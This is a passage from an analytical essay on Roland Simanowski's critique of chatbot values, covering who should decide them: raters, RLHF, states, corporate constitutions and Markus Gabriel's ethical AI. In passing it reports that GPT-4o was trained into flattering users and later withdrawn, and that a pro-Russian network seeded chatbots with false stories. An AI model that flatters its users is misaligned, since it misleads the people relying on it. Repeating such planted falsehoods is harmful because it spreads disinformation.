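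The evidence on style is somewhat better than the evidence on moral views. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who wrote with automatic suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts with more standard phrases. This supports Simanowski's idea of a levelled-out language, at least while people are writing with the suggestions. It does not show that the effect lasts once the suggestions are gone, or that a more predictable sentence expresses a more conventional moral view. To test for an effect on moral views, researchers would have to follow chatbot users for months and measure whether their moral judgements grew more alike than those of people who did not use a chatbot.

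### Simanowski's own trials

In his January 2026 essay, Simanowski adds three observations of his own. The first is the cosmetics set for girls and the experiment kit for boys, and the second is the two models' different answers about Columbus Day. The third is that requests for a picture of "a German" always produced white people. He offers these as starting points for lessons, so it would be unfair to judge them as studies. But he also treats them as signs of how the machines work, without naming the models or giving the number of attempts.

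A single answer can show that something is possible, so one answer such as the cosmetics set would refute the claim that chatbots no longer produce gender stereotypes. But one answer cannot show how often this happens, because the same chatbot may answer differently the next time.

The gift example is the best of the three because it contains a comparison. If only the word "girl" or "boy" changes, the difference in the answers may come from that word or from chance. A model that picked one of the two presents at random for each child would produce this stereotyped pair one time in four. Fifty requests for each sex, all in new chats and with the same age and budget, would be enough to show which explanation is right.

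When Simanowski then asked the model for its reasons, it apologised at once for the stereotypes and suggested gender-neutral presents. So the model could produce a different list when someone objected, but its apology, like ChatGPT's agreement with him in 2023, is poor evidence of how the model works.

The strength of Simanowski's picture example depends on how many attempts lie behind the word "always". Most Germans are white, so one picture of a white German is not evidence of distortion. A hundred in a row would be a distortion, because the generator would be presenting the majority as everybody. Ten in a row would be less conclusive, since a generator that showed a non-white person a quarter of the time would still produce only white people in about one out of eighteen series of ten. If "always" rests on many attempts, this is his best illustration of how a machine can erase a minority.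 But image generators learn from pictures, so the result would not show that a language model does the same with opinions.

The Columbus Day example is the weakest. Without repeated attempts, nobody can tell whether the two models differ or whether each would sometimes approve of the holiday's second name and sometimes decline to comment. Simanowski could use the Brookings researchers' controls by asking in one new chat whether the second name is a good idea, asking in another whether it is a bad one, and repeating both questions with each model. Only a difference that persisted would be good evidence that the models have different outlooks.

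Filk objects that Simanowski works as an essayist, not as an empirical researcher, and that the book presents studies on bias, fine-tuning and training data selectively. The short texts are also selective, leaving out the texts that GPT-3 summarised faithfully, the stereotypes that survived retraining, and the fact that researchers had deliberately slanted the writing assistant. These omissions don't make his main points false, but they make the evidence look more clear-cut than it is.

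His failure to distinguish between models weakens his argument more. GPT-3 before its training as an assistant, a copy retrained on 80 answers, ChatGPT in January 2023 and a writing aid with secret instructions all appear in it as the same language machine, although they behaved very differently. Filk concludes that Simanowski's theses have yet to be tested empirically. Among other things, Filk wants to know how people's use of language changes over time as they work with these models, and whether their writing styles measurably converge.

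## Who may decide: the proposals and what has been done

If a company can shift a chatbot's values for a few hundred dollars, the hard question is who has the right to do it. In his 2023 essay in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, Simanowski considers the candidates proposed by then, from the majority to the machine itself, and has doubts about all of them. He notes that people don't even agree on whether to find the right values by reasoning or by observing what people want. Companies and governments acted without waiting for an answer, so his objections can now be compared with what they did.

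### Majorities and the mathematisation of ethics

A majority in the training data is a majority of texts, so people who publish a lot count many times over. Simanowski jokes about this in his January 2026 essay. ChatGPT's answer to him was that schools should teach pupils to question chatbots as well as use them, and he suspected that this was copied from him and everyone who agrees with him. He suggests that they need only write enough to dominate the part of the model that deals with media education. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, has tried this in earnest. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and in March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of NewsGuard's tests.

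Letting raters decide looks fairer, but OpenAI had used about 40 contractors, not the millions of users Simanowski had in mind. He also seems to have misread the OpenAI post he cites, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* He takes OpenAI to be praising the ratings as a way to avoid concentrating power. The post describes reviewers who follow the company's guidelines rather than deciding the rules themselves, and it mentions concentration of power when discussing a separate plan to ask the public about the rules.

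His main objection still holds after the correction, because raters do not have to defend their rankings and the answer most of them prefer wins. Simanowski suspects that this mathematisation of ethics, as well as of morality, is AI's real message. German philosophers generally use *Moral* for the norms people hold and *Ethik* for the reasoned examination of those norms. Counting preferences is a fair way to find out which norms people hold, but not to judge whether those norms are good.

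In *Sprachmaschinen*, Simanowski extends the charge to truth. Filk quotes him as writing that the number becomes a "God's standpoint" and that whatever most people think about the world is true. Filk contrasts this with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea of a consensus that people reach by arguing. Filk also doubts that humans do so much better, since Bruno Latour and Donna Haraway have shown how far scientific facts depend on networks and power. He suggests that Simanowski could reply that people can at least question their own assumptions.

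The mathematics of RLHF supports Simanowski's case more strongly than his own argument does. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that the chatbot gives each answer half the time before RLHF. The reward model then scores A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. If training works perfectly, the chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B become 70/30 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. When β is 1, the chatbot gives A 70 per cent of the time. When β is 0.2, it gives A about 99 per cent of the time and almost never gives the answer that 30 per cent of raters preferred.

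Still, Simanowski does not object to voting itself. In his essay for the Humanistische Union, he describes how Germans settle conflicts between value systems through elections, with all their bizarre coalitions and horse-trading, and he proposes that pupils end a lesson by voting on which values the AI should have. But voters and pupils can argue with one another before they vote, unlike contractors who rank answers on their own. His objection applies better to voting without debate.

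### Correcting for the people left out

Supporters of "algorithmic reparation" want to give extra weight to data from groups that have had little say, much as a quota does. On Simanowski's account, they ask whether an AI changes power relations, not whether it is good or fair. He objects that a chatbot built this way would present the world as one political camp thinks it should be. His example is critical race theory, a much-disputed American school of thought about racism in law and institutions.

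This kind of correction embarrassed Google in February 2024, when its Gemini image generator produced black and Asian people for users who asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Simanowski complains of the reverse, that a request for "a German" always produced white people. Google's staff had decided on the correction, and users learned of it only because the results were absurd.

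The best reply to Simanowski is that a quota for languages is much less partisan than a quota for opinions. AI Singapore, a research programme, released the first SEA-LION models in 2023. It reported that Southeast Asian languages made up 13 per cent of their training data, compared with 0.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. Adding more Thai text did not require anyone to decide what Thais ought to think, but a programme funded by one government did have to choose which Thai texts to add.

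### A chatbot for each user

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in January 2023 that each society should tell the AI which values to follow, and then that each individual could do so. Simanowski considers this the ultimate filter bubble. In the Humanistische Union essay, he compares it to driving out the devil with Beelzebub, because people would escape a foreign outlook by hearing only their own.

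He also thinks that companies drop such plans easily. He writes that Facebook never carried out Zuckerberg's 2017 plan to give users personal control over nudity and violence, and that about a year and a half later Zuckerberg was promising to obey local content laws and asking governments for instructions.

The evidence on filter bubbles is less alarming than Simanowski assumes. In an experiment that Nyhan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, Facebook cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of some 23,000 users during the 2020 American election. The researchers found no measurable effect on the users' political attitudes. This is only a partial answer to Simanowski, because a chatbot could be worse than a news feed, since it can generate new arguments for whatever its user already believes.

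Simanowski doubted in 2023 that Microsoft would let users personalise the version of ChatGPT it was building into its search engine. OpenAI itself introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT that July and added a choice of ready-made personalities in 2025. Users still don't have the final say, because OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then the user's. A user can make ChatGPT blunt or cynical but cannot switch off the rule against helping with a chemical weapon. This limit seems unavoidable, because users can only be left to decide matters that concern nobody else, though OpenAI decides which matters those are.

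### What states have ordered

Simanowski's objection to letting states decide is his least clear. He would prefer regional solutions, but he worries about governments regaining control of information. He counts Germany's stricter internet rules, along with Russia's and China's, as part of that trend. He also considers agreement on values unlikely even within one country. The obvious reply is that democracies routinely decide things on which people disagree, and voters can remove a government more easily than they can remove the head of OpenAI.

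China has gone furthest. In July 2023 its internet regulator and six other agencies issued measures that require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A technical document of 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, sets out a test for this. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. Officials chose these values without a free vote, and conformity to them is measured in percentages, which makes this a very clear case of mathematisation in Simanowski's sense.

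In the United States, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites Gemini's pictures as an example of what went wrong. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. Many Americans would dispute that, so the president took a side while demanding neutrality. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to put the requirements into contracts. The order does not apply to what companies sell to the public, though a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

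One clause bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It deserves more attention than the title because Simanowski complains that users cannot notice the values in a chatbot's answers, and disclosure would help whichever party is in power.

The European Union relies mainly on disclosure and leaves the choice of most values to the companies. In 2023, Simanowski defended the European Parliament's wish to classify ChatGPT and similar systems as high-risk, which would have forced companies to reveal their training data. The law that the EU eventually passed does not treat chatbots as high-risk in themselves, but since August 2025 it has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content.

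### Constitutions, and the machine as adviser

Altman later changed his "dream scenario". In a March 2023 podcast, he imagined people deciding on an AI's values together, much as Americans once drew up their constitution. Simanowski takes the change as a sign that Altman does not know what he wants, and thinks such an agreement is very unlikely, especially at the United Nations.

Simanowski dismisses the idea too quickly, because a constitution can leave most disputes open and still settle who decides them. Companies have also tried modest versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans for rules a chatbot should follow. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version emphasised impartiality and access for disabled people more,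 and a model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version. Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank answers to contested requests and explain their rankings, so this time the company had reasons as well as votes. It compared the results with its Model Spec, found broad agreement, and changed some passages where people had disagreed with it. In each exercise, the company that ran it decided what to do with the results.

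Anthropic calls its January 2026 document for Claude a constitution, but the company's staff wrote it and nobody outside the company voted on it. The staff explain their reasons at length because they want Claude to understand the rules and ideally agree with them. Giving reasons answers the charge of mathematisation better than anything else here.

Anthropic also asked its existing models to comment on the text, a small step towards letting the AI itself decide, the last option on Simanowski's list. He cites the philosopher William MacAskill for the idea that an AI could work out what the future would look like under competing value systems and find the one that does humanity the most good. Simanowski says only that people cannot wait for this. A better objection is that the AI could not compare the results without already knowing what counts as good, which is the question it was meant to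 settle.

### Markus Gabriel's ethical AI

The Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel expects much more of machines. In *The New Ethics of AI* (2024), he proposed that people build an AI system together to study and improve human moral thinking. His book *Ethische Intelligenz* followed in February 2026, and in June phil.COLOGNE billed him and Simanowski for the same panel at *The Long Night of Artificial Intelligence*.

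In an extract from the book printed in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Gabriel (2026) argues that people speak mainly to express feelings. A couple quarrelling over who takes out the rubbish, for example, are also quarrelling about how they feel. Chatbot users therefore reveal their inner lives, including patterns they have not noticed. He thinks ethics begins when people put their feelings into words, because only then can they judge which impulses to follow and which to restrain. He concludes that developers can and should build AI that improves people morally.

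The ability to read feelings can also be used to exploit people, as Gabriel acknowledges. In an interview for the Gulbenkian Foundation's *Subjectivity is as real as the moon and the Lisbon earthquake* (2026), he said that present systems detect emotional patterns in order to manipulate people for large corporations. He agrees with Simanowski that AI isn't neutral. According to Das Goetheanum's *We Do Not Know*, he told a festival audience in Cologne that the outcome depends particularly on who builds it.

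They disagree about whether there is a right answer to find. Gabriel is a moral realist: he believes that there are objective moral values that hold for everybody and that people can come to know. If he is right, choosing a chatbot's values is partly a matter of knowledge, and a majority can be mistaken. But a review of his *Moral Progress in Dark Times* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that he does not address how people know moral truths. A company choosing a chatbot's values would need that explanation, since its competitor may also claim to know them.

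Gabriel wants companies to do the work by becoming laboratories of moral innovation under what he calls ethical capitalism, with a European investment centre to fund them. He says Europeans should not just invoke "European values" but work them out with like-minded partners in countries such as Japan, India and Brazil. This is more practical than anything Simanowski offers, but it relies on customers paying for moral improvement, even though users who clicked thumbs-up on GPT-4o helped train it to flatter them.

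It is not quite clear how much Gabriel would hand over to AI. In *Kant war ein Schwachkopf*, Bos reported on a festival debate under a headline saying that Gabriel would leave moral questions to AI. phil.COLOGNE's *Ethical Intelligence* describes his proposal more mildly, as AI agents that understand a society's values and support people morally. The newspaper extract mostly fits the milder version, though in it Gabriel also writes of using AI to steer ethical progress.

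Part of Simanowski's January 2026 essay can be read as a reply to Gabriel, although he does not mention him. He discusses a German research proposal to have AI answer hateful comments on social media, which volunteers of the initiative #ichbinhier ("I am here") have done on Facebook since 2016. If bots took over, he argues, good and bad bots would enter an arms race, nobody would have a reason to listen to an objection that probably came from a machine, and the volunteers would no longer feel like active citizens. Much of this argument depends on the bots posing as people, so it is weaker against a chatbot that someone knowingly consults, though the worry about losing practice applies to both.

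Some evidence supports Gabriel's position. Simanowski mentions a study of an AI that talks people out of conspiracy theories, and seems to mean the one Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in *Science* in 2024. After a short conversation with a chatbot, participants' belief in their chosen theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But these were mostly questions of fact, and whether a chatbot can make somebody fairer or kinder is a separate question that is harder to measure.

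### Simanowski's own answer

Simanowski puts his hopes in the public. In the January essay he asks what has become of the public debate about the moral orientation of language machines, and complains that only AI companies still have visions of the future. He thinks a society should at least prepare its citizens, which requires philosophical media literacy. Lessons about television used to cover the medium's effects on society, while lessons about the internet mostly taught people to use it efficiently and safely. He wants lessons about chatbots to do both.

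His method is to "ask twice". Pupils first ask the chatbot about a subject, then ask both it and themselves why it gave that answer and what changes when they reword the request. They might replace "Is gun ownership a human right?" with a neutral question about how gun ownership and human rights relate, to see whether the chatbot had merely been agreeing with them. Filk particularly likes the suggestion that pupils put the same question about abortion or assisted dying to several models and compare the values in the answers. This exercise is also the soundest, because it does not rely on the chatbot's account of itself.

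Filk doubts that the programme would reach everyone, because it takes leisure, education and intellectual resources, which people have unequally. He also asks whether it would work in overcrowded classrooms. Simanowski shares the concern about inequality and cites a New York Times headline about thinking becoming a luxury good. He rejects the expensive American private schools that keep technology out, because he does not see how that could work for all children in Germany. Putting one question to two chatbots costs almost nothing, but a teacher who can lead the discussion afterwards is expensive. Simanowski asks for curious and unafraid teachers without saying who will train them. The programme would also do nothing for adults who left school before 2022.

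Filk's most serious objection concerns determinism. In the book, Simanowski describes technical progress as a trap in which people keep building because they can, not because they should. Filk asks what criticism is for if the development is inevitable. The essay has the same tension. Simanowski quotes the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in 1956 that our devices are decisions already taken about us, and adds that with AI nobody seems able to reverse those decisions. Yet he also describes a test that humans could still pass by choosing to limit themselves to AI as a tool instead of pursuing autonomous general intelligence.

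The objection is somewhat weaker if one separates the existence of chatbots from their values. Perhaps nobody can stop companies from building chatbots. But OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within days, and a single order from an American president changed the terms on which his government buys chatbots. Simanowski can be pessimistic about the technology and still think it worth arguing over the values it conveys. He does not make this distinction himself, and it creates a new difficulty for him, since a well-taught pupil can see through a chatbot's values without being able to change them.

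Simanowski does not say who should decide. He wants pupils to ask what political mandate somebody has to correct the machine, but he does not say what would count as a mandate, such as a law, a vote or a seat on a board. Public debate alone cannot replace a decision-maker, because somebody has to judge what the debate has concluded and write it into the training. Employees do that now at OpenAI and Anthropic.
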